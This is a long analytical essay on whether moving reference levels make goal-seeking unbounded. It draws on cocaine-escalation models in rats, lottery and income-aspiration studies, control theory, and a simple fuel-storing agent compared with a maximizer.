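A duller response and a higher setpoint can describe the same intake. Let c be the amount of cocaine in the rat's body, and suppose that its level of reward is

reward level = B + kc

where B is the level without the drug and k is how much each unit adds. The rat stops when this equals its setpoint, h\*, so it stops at

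c = (h\* − B) / k

With h\* = 100, B = 0 and k = 1, the rat stops at 100 units. It will stop at 200 if h\* rises to 200, if k falls to ½, or if B falls to −100. Anybody who sees only that it stops at 200 can't tell which of the three changed. Similarly, a room gets warmer if somebody turns up the thermostat or if the thermometer begins to read too low.

Ahmed and Koob have used both descriptions, with "change in hedonic set point" in the title of their 1998 paper and "an allostatic decrease in reward function" in the title of their 2005 modeling paper. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) turns the second into the first by representing the reward system's lost sensitivity as a rise in the basal level that rewards are measured against.

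The choice between a higher setpoint and a duller response matters more for predicting how the animal will value other rewards. In the 2017 model, a larger gap makes any given step toward the setpoint more valuable. With a squared gap, a boost of 10 from a level of 0 is worth 1,900 if the setpoint is 100 (100² − 90²) and 3,900 if it is 200. If the electric current raises the same internal variable as cocaine, an escalated rat should therefore be willing to work for a weaker current than before. Instead, the thresholds rose. Keramati and colleagues don't report simulating this experiment, and the current may well act on something else. But taken at face value, the 2002 result fits a duller response better than it fits their version of a higher setpoint.

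Keramati and colleagues' own suggestion about the brain also fits this view. Cocaine raises dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and rats hold it at a higher level after escalation than before. Keramati and colleagues propose that the rat is really regulating the activity of neurons that dopamine excites. If long use makes those neurons less active, the rat needs more dopamine to restore their old level of activity. They call the idea preliminary, and the evidence for the possible causes is mixed. For example, people and monkeys show a loss of one type of dopamine receptor, but rats don't show it consistently.

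On that account, the target for the neurons stays fixed, but reaching it takes more dopamine, and so more cocaine. Whether the reference level has drifted then depends on the choice of controlled variable, as it did with the need for novelty. The reference level has risen if the variable is cocaine, but not if it is neuronal activity. Either way, the rat takes more cocaine, and its intake can be limited only by how dull the response can get or how high the target can go.

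### Wanting without a setpoint

Escalation may have a different cause. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated use makes the brain increasingly responsive to cues associated with the drug. In their incentive-sensitization theory, these cues gain "incentive salience", so they attract the animal and make it want the drug even as it likes the drug less. The theory can also explain some of the evidence for setpoints. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes rats that worked harder for cocaine across the dose curve after taking heroin for ten days. The researchers who ran the experiment interpreted this upward shift as a sign that cocaine had become more reinforcing.

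Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, tried to separate the explanations in 37 genetically diverse rats. The rats had ten two-hour self-administration sessions, then about three weeks of six-hour sessions. Before, between and after these phases, the researchers gave each rat an infusion of cocaine that it hadn't triggered itself and measured how far it moved. Fourteen rats moved more in the last test than in the first, which the researchers counted as sensitization, and 22 moved less, which they counted as tolerance. The two groups took the same amount of cocaine throughout.

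The rats' behavior in the 15 minutes before the lever came out did predict intake. The researchers used video-tracking software to measure how far each rat moved and how often its nose entered the area where the active lever would appear. They combined the two measures from three of the later two-hour sessions into a score. The score's correlation with intake was 0.61 in the first week of six-hour sessions and 0.59 in the second. In the third week, the correlation fell to 0.17, too low to distinguish from chance, because the less eager rats had caught up in both seeking and intake.

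The word "drives" in the title is too strong, because nobody manipulated the rats' eagerness. The eager rats were already taking more cocaine during the two-hour phase, when eagerness and intake had a correlation of 0.65, so taking more may have made them eager. Ramborger and colleagues also note that an earlier study found a dissociation between incentive salience and escalation.

The negative result is more solid, though the study grouped rats by any change in movement, however small, which would blur a real difference. The result counts against the idea that rats escalate because cocaine has come to stimulate their movements more, or less, and against a simple division in which short access produces sensitization and long access produces tolerance. But it is only weak evidence against the setpoint theory. The study measured neither a setpoint nor a reward threshold, and a drug can lose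 its effect on movement without losing its effect on reward, or the reverse. Ahmed and Koob never said that changes in movement drove escalation, and Ahmed co-authored a 2006 paper on the dissociation of movement sensitization from compulsive cocaine use.

The defender could even claim the positive result as support. A rat with a higher setpoint has a wider gap between that setpoint and its current state while it waits for the lever, so it should linger where the lever comes out. If every rat's setpoint is near its upper limit by the third week, earlier differences between rats should stop mattering, as they did. Ramborger and colleagues allow that the eagerness may partly reflect a shifted hedonic setpoint and the distress of withdrawal, and leave it to further studies to separate the causes.

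Two of their findings are harder to fit into the 2017 model. First, the rats' intake increased even with two hours of access a day, below the simulated threshold of three hours. This may only show that they were still learning to use the lever, which the simulated rats had learned beforehand, and the threshold need not be the same for a different strain. Second, during the six-hour phase, the rats were more active and more drawn to the lever area after two or three days without cocaine than after a single night. The model predicts the opposite, because h is back at 0 by the next morning and the setpoint falls with every further day of abstinence. The gap should therefore be smaller after a weekend, and the rats less eager.

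The best reply is probably that how eagerly a rat seeks cocaine and how much it takes before stopping are different quantities. Keramati and colleagues cite work from 2014 in which rats' craving for cocaine grew over days or weeks of abstinence while their intake fell. A setpoint that recovers would explain the lower intake, and cues that gain salience would explain the craving. If that is right, a rising setpoint can still explain how much the rats take, despite the weekend result, but it can't explain how strongly they want to start.

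## Do people want more once they have more?

Unlike rats, people can tell researchers how satisfied they are and how much would be enough for them. Their answers are evidence about two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the pleasure of a gain fades, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. The other is that people's reference level, the level they aim for, rises.

Pleasure can fade without a person's target rising, and the reverse can also happen. Somebody who moves to a flat with a sea view may stop noticing the view within a year and still have no wish to move again. A stamp collector may enjoy his thousandth stamp as much as his first and now want a second thousand. The collector resembles the two-rule thermostat because his target has risen. Fading pleasure can make people seek more, but only if they are trying to hold the pleasure itself at some level, as the escalating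 rats seemed to do with cocaine.

### Does the pleasure of a gain last?

The most famous evidence for fading comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took significantly less pleasure in a series of mundane events. Brickman and colleagues had predicted this for two reasons, neither of which requires the winners to aim for anything higher: ordinary pleasures may seem dull next to the thrill of winning, and the new pleasures that money buys may wear off.

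The study compared different people after the event and did not follow the same people through it, so it can't distinguish happiness that rose and then faded from happiness that never rose. With 22 winners, it could also easily have missed a real effect.

In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) analyzed responses that 3,362 Swedish lottery players gave 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared players only with others who had the same chances of winning each prize, so that luck alone determined who won more. On average, winning $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This effect is small, but it is close to what the difference in satisfaction between richer and poorer Swedes would predict if the prize is treated as about $6,000 of extra income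 a year for 20 years. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Lindqvist and colleagues also converted the 1978 result to the same units and got 0.014 standard deviations of happiness per $100,000, almost the same as their own estimate of 0.016. The margin of error around the older figure runs from about −0.035 to 0.063, so the 1978 data are compatible with no effect or with one larger than the Swedish effect on life satisfaction. The conversion assumes that each extra dollar raises happiness as much as the last, which is doubtful for prizes that averaged over a million dollars.

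The gain in life satisfaction showed little sign of fading. Among players who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was still 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, so they had not fully adapted to the win. But the survey reached each player only once, and none within five years of winning, so it would have missed an early rise that faded in the first few years. The timing of wins wasn't random either, so early and late winners may differ in other ways.

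The effect on one of the Swedish measures, winners' satisfaction with their finances, was smaller for those who had won longer ago. The average rise was 0.067 standard deviations per $100,000, and the researchers had not planned in advance to compare earlier and later winners. The earlier winners' standard for a good financial situation may have risen, or they may have had less of the money left, since earlier work found that Swedish winners spend their prizes gradually.

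Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, provide the missing "before" measurement. The psychologist Richard Lucas reviewed the evidence from large panels in 2007 and concluded that people adapt more fully to some life events than to others. On average, people who marry become more satisfied around the wedding and return to their earlier level within a few years. Unemployment, divorce, disability and the death of a spouse are associated with much longer-lasting changes in satisfaction, and people differ considerably in how far they recover.

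Even where reported satisfaction returns to its old level, the cause may be a change in how people use the scale. A man who answers 7 out of 10 before a promotion and again two years after it may have stopped enjoying the job, or he may now reserve an 8 for something better than he had previously imagined. Neither would show that he wants another promotion, so it is better to ask him that directly.

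### The income that people call enough

Around 1970, the Dutch economist Bernard van Praag began asking people the Income Evaluation Question. Respondents see verbal labels, from "a very low income" to "a very good income", and write down the amount each label would mean in their own circumstances. In most satisfaction surveys, respondents instead rate the income they already have.

People with higher incomes write down higher amounts. Van Praag (2004), in *The Connexion between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction*, calls this "preference drift" and measures it with a coefficient, α. If y is a household's income and μ is the average of the logarithms of the amounts it writes down, then for households of the same size

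μ = α ln y + constant

If α is 0, rich and poor agree on what a good income is, while if it is 1, people with 10 percent more income set the amount 10 percent higher. Van Praag puts α at about 0.5 to 0.6. He notes that the psychologists Brickman and Campbell, whose phrase "hedonic treadmill" dates from 1971, leaned towards complete adaptation, an α of 1, but that he could not confirm this in his data.

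Suppose a woman earns 3,000 a month, which she considers a middling income, and her income then doubles. With an α of 0.6, her idea of a middling income eventually rises to about 4,550. She expected to earn twice a middling income but ends up earning about a third more than one. On van Praag's logarithmic scale, 40 percent of the expected improvement is left. He therefore distinguishes between the curve for how people judge a prospective raise by their current standard, which makes it look large, and the curve for how they judge it by their new standard once they have it.

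Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, found a similar pattern in Switzerland. In interviews from the early 1990s, some 4,500 people said what monthly household income they would consider "sufficient". A 10 percent higher income went with a 4.2 percent higher sufficient income, holding constant factors such as age, education and household size. In a separate survey, a 10 percent higher household income in 1999 went with a 4.5 percent higher minimum that households said they needed in 2000.

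When the coefficient is below one, the income people call sufficient rises more slowly than their actual income, so a person who starts with too little can catch up. The table below follows someone who always reaches the income she last called sufficient and then names a new amount. It uses Stutzer's coefficient of 0.42 and assumes that at the survey's average income, about 5,650 francs, she would give the average answer, about 4,420 francs.

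| Monthly income (francs) | Income she calls sufficient |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,860 |
| 2,860 | 3,320 |
| 3,320 | 3,540 |
| 3,540 | 3,630 |
| 3,700 | 3,700 |
| 5,650 | 4,420 |

Her target rises each time she reaches it, but by a smaller amount each time, and at about 3,700 francs she has enough. Above that, she has more than enough. With a coefficient of 1, someone who wanted 10 percent more than they had would still want 10 percent more at any income.

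### How far to trust the coefficient

The table uses differences between people to infer how one person changes, and neither van Praag's estimate nor Stutzer's justifies that by itself. People who always wanted a lot may have gone on to earn a lot, in which case their income didn't raise their aspirations. Stutzer replies that, according to work by the economist Richard Easterlin, young people from different social groups have fairly similar material aspirations, which diverge only later in life. People who understate their income may also understate what would be sufficient, which would create a correlation even where none exists. Random errors in reported income would instead make the coefficient look too small. So the true figure could be above or below 0.42, though it could be as high as 1 only if the errors were large.

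Stutzer also asked whether people's finances had been better or worse in the past. Among people with the same income today, those who used to be much better off named a sufficient income about 13 percent higher than those whose situation hadn't changed. Those who used to be much worse off named one only about 4 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Aspirations thus seem to rise more fully after a gain than they fall after a loss, like a ratchet. The evidence is thin, because respondents judged for themselves what counted as "much better" or "much worse", and the people who chose the first may have seen larger changes than those who chose the second.

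The income people call sufficient also rises with their neighbours' income. In communities where the average income was 10 percent higher, people with the same personal income named a figure 1.9 percent higher. Higher rents and prices could explain part of this, but they should affect people equally whether or not they have contact with their neighbours. The effect was 2.3 percent for people who had such contact and 1.2 percent for those who didn't, though this difference is of borderline statistical significance.

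This bears on a puzzle that Easterlin raised in 1974. Richer people in a country are on average more satisfied than poorer ones, yet industrialised countries have not become more satisfied as they have grown richer. Easterlin's explanation, which Stutzer adopts, is that aspirations rise in step with everyone's income. But Stutzer's own coefficients imply that if every income in a community rose by 10 percent, aspirations would rise by only about 6 percent, 4 because of people's own incomes and 2 because of their neighbours'. People might also compare themselves with the whole country or with families on television, which a study of differences between Swiss communities would not detect. Unless such comparisons make up the difference, rising aspirations explain only part of the puzzle.

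Stutzer finds that the gap between income and aspiration matters for satisfaction. At a given sufficient income, doubling a household's actual income goes with about 0.30 more points of life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. At a given actual income, doubling the sufficient income goes with 0.27 fewer points. The two effects nearly cancel, as they should if people care only about the gap. The pleasure of a gain could therefore fade partly because the standard rises, and a coefficient of about a half fits the Swedish finding that some of the satisfaction lasts. Dissatisfaction could also raise aspirations, because unhappy people may hope that more money would help and so name a higher figure. When Stutzer left out the 137 least satisfied people, the effect of aspirations shrank but did not disappear.

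### Does "sufficient" mean "I would stop here"?

A survey answer may not reveal a person's reference level. The average Swiss household in Stutzer's data had 5,653 francs a month and called 4,422 sufficient. If 4,422 francs were its reference level, it would have had no reason to want a raise. Stutzer concedes that the answers may not capture people's aspirations, but says that for his purposes they only need to correlate with their real aspirations. That is enough for a study of satisfaction, but it doesn't show where people would stop wanting more. They may be aiming for the amount they call "good" or "very good", or for no particular amount.

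People's responses to windfalls are more direct evidence, but they are hard to interpret. In the earlier work on Swedish lottery winners, the winners reduced their work modestly and spread the reduction over many years. Somebody with a fixed target for wealth might work much less after a large prize, while somebody whose target had risen by the full size of the prize might not work any less. The winners fall in between, which is consistent with a target that rises by part of the gain. It is also consistent with an open-ended wish for money in which each extra amount is worth a little less than the last, and many people also work for reasons other than money. Economists can also model similar behaviour as habit, without any target.

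### Who raises the goal?

Experiments on goal-setting avoid this difficulty because participants state a target and then try to reach it. The psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues reviewed the early experiments in 1944. In a typical experiment, a person throws rings at a peg, learns the score and says what score to aim for next. People tended to aim somewhat above their last score, raising the goal after a success and lowering it after a failure. The difference between the new goal and the last score is the *margin*. Stutzer's average household shows no such margin above what it has, since the income it calls sufficient is lower than its actual income. This is another reason to doubt that a sufficient income is the same thing as a goal.

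Psychologists disagree about what these rising goals imply about human motivation. Albert Bandura, known for his work on people's confidence in their own abilities, and Edwin Locke, who developed the theory that specific, difficult goals improve performance, set out one side in a 2003 paper. They argued that negative feedback, which only closes gaps, is at most half of the explanation. In their view, people also create gaps by setting goals beyond anything they have achieved, and when they reach one, they often set a harder one. Locke had argued earlier that if people only wanted to be rid of the gap, they could lower the goal or never set one.

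The main target of this argument was control theory, which explains behaviour by feedback loops. Its best-known statement in psychology is William Powers's book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). Powers arranged the loops in a hierarchy, in which a higher loop acts by changing the reference level of a lower one. For example, a driver who wants to arrive by noon and is running late raises her target speed. This creates a discrepancy in the loop that controls her speed, but she does it to remove another discrepancy, between her expected arrival time and noon. Control theorists think that people who succeed and then aim higher are doing the same thing, and that the new goal serves some other reference level they have not yet reached.

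This is a good answer to the claim that feedback loops can't create discrepancies, but it doesn't settle whether the goal will stop rising, because that depends on what the higher loop controls. Suppose two runners can each run 10 kilometres without stopping. Both train for 11, manage it and then train for 12. The first wants to be able to finish a marathon, so her target stops rising at about 42 kilometres. The second wants to run a kilometre further each season than the season before. Her higher reference level, an increase of one kilometre per season, never changes, so to keep meeting it she has to raise the distance every season for as long as she runs.

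Both runners fit Powers's scheme, each with a fixed reference level at the top, and after 12 kilometres they look the same. But the first runner's distance goal is bounded over the whole future, while the second's is bounded only at each moment and in rate. To tell such goals apart, we need to know what the higher loop measures and whether some finite distance, income or score would satisfy it for good, not just that a higher loop sets the goal.

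The higher reference level may itself move. The marathon runner may finish her race and then want to run 100 kilometres. A control theorist can explain this with a third loop above the second, but then has to explain what moves the third loop's reference level. Powers ended this regress by proposing that the hierarchy's organisation ultimately depends on "intrinsic" variables, such as the body's basic physiological states, whose reference levels are inherited. When these variables are in error for long enough, the system reorganises the loops until the errors are corrected. This solution relies on an assumption about biology, much as the simulated rats relied on an upper limit of 200. It also does not solve the second runner's problem, because a fixed need at the top can still require more and more of something lower down.

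Bandura and Locke don't say where people's goals stop rising either, but in their account it depends on confidence. In Bandura's view, some people who have just reached a hard goal feel more capable and aim higher, while others doubt that they could manage such an effort again and aim lower. If that is right, a person's goals may stop rising because she has lost confidence, and she would look satisfied to others even though she would still prefer to achieve more.

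## When does a moving reference level remove the bound?

Doses of cocaine, pay rises and personal bests can raise a reference level, while abstinence, bodily limits and lost confidence can hold it down. A small model shows which combinations let the level rise forever.

Suppose an agent keeps a store of fuel. The controlled variable, x, is the amount in the store, and the reference level, r, starts at 100 units. At each step the agent adds or burns fuel until x matches r, apart from a random error, e, which is as likely to be high as low and has a standard deviation of 1. Then the reference level changes:

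x = r + e

new r = r + a(x + m − r) − k(r − r₀)

At each step, r moves a fraction a of the way toward the amount just attained, x, plus a margin, m. It also moves a fraction k of the way back toward its starting value, r₀. If a is 0.1, m and k are 0, and an error leaves 102 units in the store, r moves from 100 to 100.2. Since x − r is the error, e, the change in r at each step is a(e + m) − k(r − r₀).

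| Rule | a | m | k | r after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking alone | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 100, give or take 3 |
| Fixed margin | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | about 200 |
| Proportional margin | 0.1 | 10% of r | 0 | about 2.1 million |
| Uneven tracking | 0.1 up, 0.02 down | 0 | 0 | about 132 |
| Fixed margin with recovery | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | about 110 |

Under tracking alone, each error moves r by a tenth of the error's size. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, so after n steps r is typically about 0.1 × √n from where it started, or 3.2 after 1,000 steps. It is equally likely to have risen or fallen.

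With a fixed margin of 1, the agent aims one unit above what it has just attained. The reference level r moves only a tenth of the way to that target, so it rises by 0.1 per step. The ring-throwers in Lewin's review followed roughly this rule when they aimed a little above their last score.

With a proportional margin, the agent aims 10 percent higher, like a person who always wants 10 percent more than she has. The reference level then grows by 1 percent a step and doubles about every 70 steps.

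Uneven tracking ratchets the reference level r upward even if the agent has no wish for more. The average error is about 0.8 units in size. In ten typical steps, five upward errors raise r by 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 and five downward errors lower it by 5 × 0.016 = 0.08, for a net gain of 0.32, or about 32 over 1,000 steps. The whole gain comes from luck, because the agent treats good luck as normal and mostly ignores bad luck. The ratchet therefore needs disturbances to the controlled variable x as well as uneven updating. If x never strayed from r, the level would not move, and if the errors were twice as large, it would rise twice as fast.

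With a fixed margin, recovery eventually stops r from rising because it grows with r's distance from its starting value, while the margin adds the same 0.1 each step. At 5 units above the start, recovery removes 0.05 a step, and at 10 units it removes the full 0.1. In general, r settles am/k above its starting value.

### What removes the bound

A moving reference level removes the bound only when its movement is biased upward, neither recovery nor a cap offsets that bias, and the agent can keep reaching each new level.

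Tracking alone is a borderline case, because r has no trend but its typical distance from its starting value keeps growing, reaching about 100 after a million steps. Given unlimited time, it would pass any level. A recovery of 0.01 is enough to keep r typically within 0.7 of its starting value.

Engineers can also make moving levels depend on a fixed target. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, trained an agent to balance a simulated pole, with one point for each step and at most 200 points per attempt. They set a fixed overall target of 195 points. From this the agent computes a separate aspiration level for each situation it meets, and these levels move as its results improve. Once its average score reaches 195, each level drops to the best value the agent already expects, and it stops exploring. The agent still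 picks the action with the highest expected value after that, so it doesn't limit its score to 195.

How much recovery an agent needs depends on the margin. With a fixed margin, the level eventually settles if each step's recovery is any steady fraction k of the distance from the start. With k = 0.001, it would settle 100 units above the start. A proportional margin is harder to stop because the push grows with the level. In the example above, the push is 0.01r and the pull is k(r − 100). If k is 0.02, they balance at r = 200. If k is 0.01, the push exceeds the pull by 1 at every level, so r rises by one unit a step forever. If k is below 0.01, r again grows exponentially. Recovery can also fail against a constant push if the recovery is constant in size, as in the cocaine model, where only the cap of 200 stops the climb under long daily access.

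An upward drift can slow down and still have no limit. The thermostat whose steps shrank from 1° to ½° to ¼° never passed 22°C. But an agent with a fixed margin of 1 might track the average of everything it has ever attained, so that a is 1 at the first step, ½ at the second, ⅓ at the third and so on. Its reference level then rises by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which reaches about 7.5 after 1,000 steps and 14 after a million, and keeps growing without limit.

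The agent's surroundings may stop the climb instead. Suppose the fuel tank holds 150 units. Ignoring random errors, the agent with a fixed margin fills it, and r rises to 151 and stays there, one unit above the most the agent can attain. Like the thermostat that could not get the room to 36°C, the agent never stops trying. If the update rule capped r itself at 150, the agent would fill the tank and rest. If somebody then installed a larger tank, only the uncapped agent would start climbing again.

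### How the agent differs from a maximizer

A maximizer that always prefers more fuel, with a pump that can add up to 50 units a step, runs the pump at full capacity. An agent with a fixed margin and the same pump adds about 0.1 units a step and leaves the pump idle nearly all the time. If r is 150 and the store is full, this agent has no current use for a free delivery of 1,000 units, and accepting it would make the agent much worse off on the squared-gap score. The maximizer would accept the delivery immediately.

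| Agent | Store after 1,000 steps, pump of 50 | Store after 1,000 steps, pump of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 50,100 | 100,100 |
| Proportional margin | about 35,000 | about 64,000 |
| Fixed margin | about 200 | about 200 |

The fixed-margin agent's pace depends on its update rule, so a better pump doesn't speed it up. But it eventually wants as much fuel as the maximizer has, and would reach 50,100 units after about 500,000 steps. The amount it wants would keep growing after that, without limit.

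A proportional margin makes the two kinds of agent much harder to tell apart. At first the agent adds only one unit a step. By about step 390, r is near 5,000 and 1 percent of it is 50, the most the pump can deliver in a step. From then on r rises faster than the store can, and the agent pumps at full power like the maximizer. It has less fuel than the maximizer only because it started slowly.

These figures assume that the agent pursues today's reference level without regard to tomorrow's. One that expected r to rise might start stockpiling early.

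Somebody might say that all such agents are "bounded in name only". Judging by the average movement of r, the three senses of "bounded" give different answers:

| Rule | At each moment | In rate | Over the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking alone | yes | yes | no, though it has no trend |
| Fixed margin | yes | yes | no |
| Proportional margin | yes, while the agent can keep up | no | no |
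| Uneven tracking | yes | yes | no |
| Fixed margin with recovery | yes | yes | yes, about 10 above the start |

The phrase describes the proportional margin fairly well, since the only bound left is a momentary one that the agent outgrows. It does not accurately describe the fixed margin, because anyone who knows that rule can predict the level a thousand steps ahead to within a few units, and a more powerful agent would not reach that level sooner.

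That defence works only if each step takes a fixed length of time. If r instead updates each time the agent reaches its target, a fixed margin doesn't bound the rate either, as with the thermostat that raised its dial after every success.

### Where aspirations settle in economic models

Economists have studied similar rules for decades, usually with an aspiration level for payoffs. In most of their models, a person tries something different when the payoff falls below this level and welcomes any payoff above it. Their proofs are therefore mainly about where the level ends up, and much less about whether the person would turn down a higher payoff.

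In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) modelled two people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player repeats an action if its payoff met the player's aspiration level, and otherwise switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The aspiration level tracks the player's payoffs and occasionally "trembles", or shifts at random.

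The trembles matter because tracking alone can settle almost anywhere. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) applies the same rule to bargaining. One player offers either an equal split, 2 each, or an unequal one, 3 for herself and 1 for the other player, who can refuse the unequal split and leave both with 0. Without trembles, play converges to a fixed pair of actions, with each player's aspiration equal to the payoff received. That pair may be the unequal offer and its refusal, in which case both players get 0 every round and are satisfied, because their aspirations are also 0.

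Napel proves that this outcome almost disappears in the long run when tracking is slow and trembles are rare. A single tremble can make one player want more than 0, and the resulting change of action may lead to a split that satisfies both. The reverse is much less likely, because aspirations of 2 or 3 would fall to 0 only after a long run of failures, and one of the players will usually have changed action by then. In a simulation with faster tracking and a tremble about once every 20 rounds, bargaining broke down in only 1.5 percent of rounds. So tracking that is the same in both directions can produce something like a ratchet if chance moves players out of a bad outcome more easily than back into it.

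Karandikar and colleagues prove a similar result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, again for slow tracking and rare trembles. In the long run, both players cooperate most of the time, so their aspirations, which follow their payoffs, must spend most of the time near the payoff for mutual cooperation. A player could get more by defecting against a cooperator, so the level does not settle at the highest payoff in the game.

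The result depends on how the aspiration is set. In *Learning aspiration in repeated games* (2005), the aspiration is the average of all past payoffs, and players end up cooperating only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is modest. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1998), in *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games*, hold aspirations fixed but require them to equal the average payoffs that result. Every fixed pair of actions meets this requirement. Even when they also require stability against small disturbances, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet the requirements in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

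An aspiration that tracks payoffs can help or hurt a single learner. *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) studied a learner who becomes more likely to repeat an action when its payoff exceeds the aspiration, and less likely when it falls short. If the aspiration starts too high, even the best action falls short, and letting the aspiration drop toward actual payoffs fixes this. But the paper shows that the adjustment also produces "probability matching", in which a learner chooses options roughly in proportion to how often they succeed. If one of two lights comes on each round, and it is the left one 70 percent of the time, a learner who always guesses left is right 70 percent of the time, but one who guesses left in 70 percent of rounds is right only 58 percent of the time. A plausible reason for the matching is that even the best option sometimes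 yields less than an aspiration close to the average payoff, so every unlucky round pushes the learner away from that option.

This learner's reference level moves only toward payoffs the learner has received, so it can never exceed the larger of its starting value and the highest payoff available. The learner also does not become a maximizer.

Occasional upward jumps in the aspiration level can be enough to stop a person from settling for a worse option. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) call a rule "realistic" if it moves the aspiration toward the best average payoff among the options tried so far. The rule is also "ambitious" if the aspiration sometimes jumps to a fixed amount above that average. Suppose one machine always pays 5 and another always pays 8. A person who starts with the first machine and an aspiration of 4 is satisfied. Her aspiration rises to 5,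 and she never tries the second machine. If her aspiration jumps to 6, she is no longer satisfied with 5, so she tries the second machine and her aspiration moves toward 8.

Later jumps will make even 8 seem too little, so she will waste some rounds on the worse machine. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore make the jumps increasingly rare but never stop them. They prove that, with finitely many options and random payoffs, the share of choices going to the best option then tends to 100 percent, whatever the starting aspiration. An agent that only checks whether it has enough can thus end up choosing as a maximizer would.

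In *Average Testing and the Efficient Boundary*, Arieli and Babichenko (2011) always apply the margin. Each of two players keeps a strategy only while its payoff exceeds her own average so far by at least a small fixed amount, and otherwise picks one at random. This is close to the fixed margin with lifetime averaging, but the game has a highest payoff. A player becomes dissatisfied again infinitely often, as her average catches up with her strategy's payoff. Arieli and Babichenko prove that, for almost all two-player games, if players choose their moves in long enough blocks, their average payoffs approach the point where neither can gain without a loss to the other.

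Without the blocks, a permanent margin still guarantees that the players keep wanting more, but they may keep searching without getting it. In one of Arieli and Babichenko's examples, they cycle through four outcomes and average 1.5 each, although alternating between the two best outcomes would give them 2 each.

In aspiration adaptation theory, which the economist Reinhard Selten first set out with Sauermann in 1962, people raise their goals deliberately. His lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) illustrates the theory with a manager who cares about profit and market share but has no formula for trading one against the other. She sets a target for each, on a scale with fixed steps, and finds out whether the pair is feasible. If it is, she raises the more urgent target by one step and checks again. When that target can go no higher, she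 tries the other. If her starting pair is infeasible, she lowers one target until she reaches a feasible pair and then tries to move up from there. She stops at a feasible pair she can't improve and carries out the plan that goes with it.

In the terms of the fuel model, her margin is one step on the scale, and she applies it until the next step is not feasible. The rule must stop if the number of feasible pairs is finite, but nothing in her goals stops it. If the firm can do more next year, her targets can rise again. She also differs from a maximizer because she never asks whether a different pair at the edge of the feasible set would have been better than the one she reached.

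Selten tested the theory on people running a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. Participants chose their own goals from variables such as profit, quality and brand awareness, and 92 percent of the final sets contained more than one goal. When a set of targets was feasible and could be improved, participants generally raised exactly one target, as the theory predicts. When the set was infeasible, they generally lowered exactly one. This is good evidence about how people with several goals adjust their targets, but weaker evidence that goals rise by themselves, because the software told participants whether an improvement was possible and the experimenters paid them according to total profit.

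Selten (2008), in *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, reports that many participants in the monopoly task reached a nearly stationary state, in which their targets almost stopped moving, and that these participants tended to earn more than the others. But some of them then broke the theory's rules to look for more profitable targets to settle on, even though they could not improve their current pair step by step.

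In another of Selten's experiments, explicit targets seemed to restrain a drift toward more risk. Participants ran a financial institution in a world with rare but severe crises. Those who set only their investments took on more risk as quiet periods went by. Those who also had to state targets, including how many defaults they wanted to be able to survive, kept their exposure steadier. Selten's explanation is that stating a target made them realise they had learned nothing about crises from the quiet periods.

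The players in these models settle only because there is a limit to what they can get. Napel builds the limit into the aspirations, so that a tremble can't make the first player aspire to more than 3, the most that player can get. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that without a finite list of options, a person with a high aspiration might try new ones indefinitely. They expect their result to carry over where similar options have similar payoffs, as with prices of $20 and $20.01, because the person then learns something about nearby options from each trial. But that helps her only if some price is best. If she were choosing how much fuel to store, and storing more always gave a higher payoff, there would be no best payoff for her aspiration to settle on.

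## Would an agent that foresees the drift still let it happen?

The fuel-storing agent fills its tank to today's reference level and ignores tomorrow's. An agent that planned ahead would know that every unit it stores now raises the level it must meet later. Whether it still lets r rise depends on how it scores its fuel, what the fuel costs and which reference level it uses to judge the future. Suppose first that it judges each step by the reference level at that step.

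### If more is always better

Let the agent's reward at each step be x − r, the amount it has above its reference level. The reference level tracks x with a = 0.1 and no recovery, and each step's reward is weighted 0.99 times as much as the previous step's.

The agent can permanently add one unit to its store. If r never moved, the unit would be worth 1 at every step, and its total value would be

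1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

With tracking, r closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, so the extra reward is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. The total is

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 1 / 0.109, or about 9.2

Foreseeing the drift reduces the unit's value to the agent by more than 90%, but the agent will still accept any permanent unit with a total cost below 9.2. The margin, m, doesn't affect this choice, because it raises r by the same amount whether or not the agent takes the unit.

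A temporary gain can leave the agent worse off than no gain. Suppose the agent has an extra unit for only one step. Under ordinary tracking, it gains 1, then loses a little at each later step while r comes back down, for a net gain of about 0.09. If r can only rise, the agent still gains 1 but loses 0.1 at every later step, which adds up to a loss of 9.9. A far-sighted agent would refuse the unit in that case, though it would accept it if it could keep it.

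### If reaching the target has a cost

Now give the agent a setpoint. At each step it tries to minimise

(x − r)² + cx

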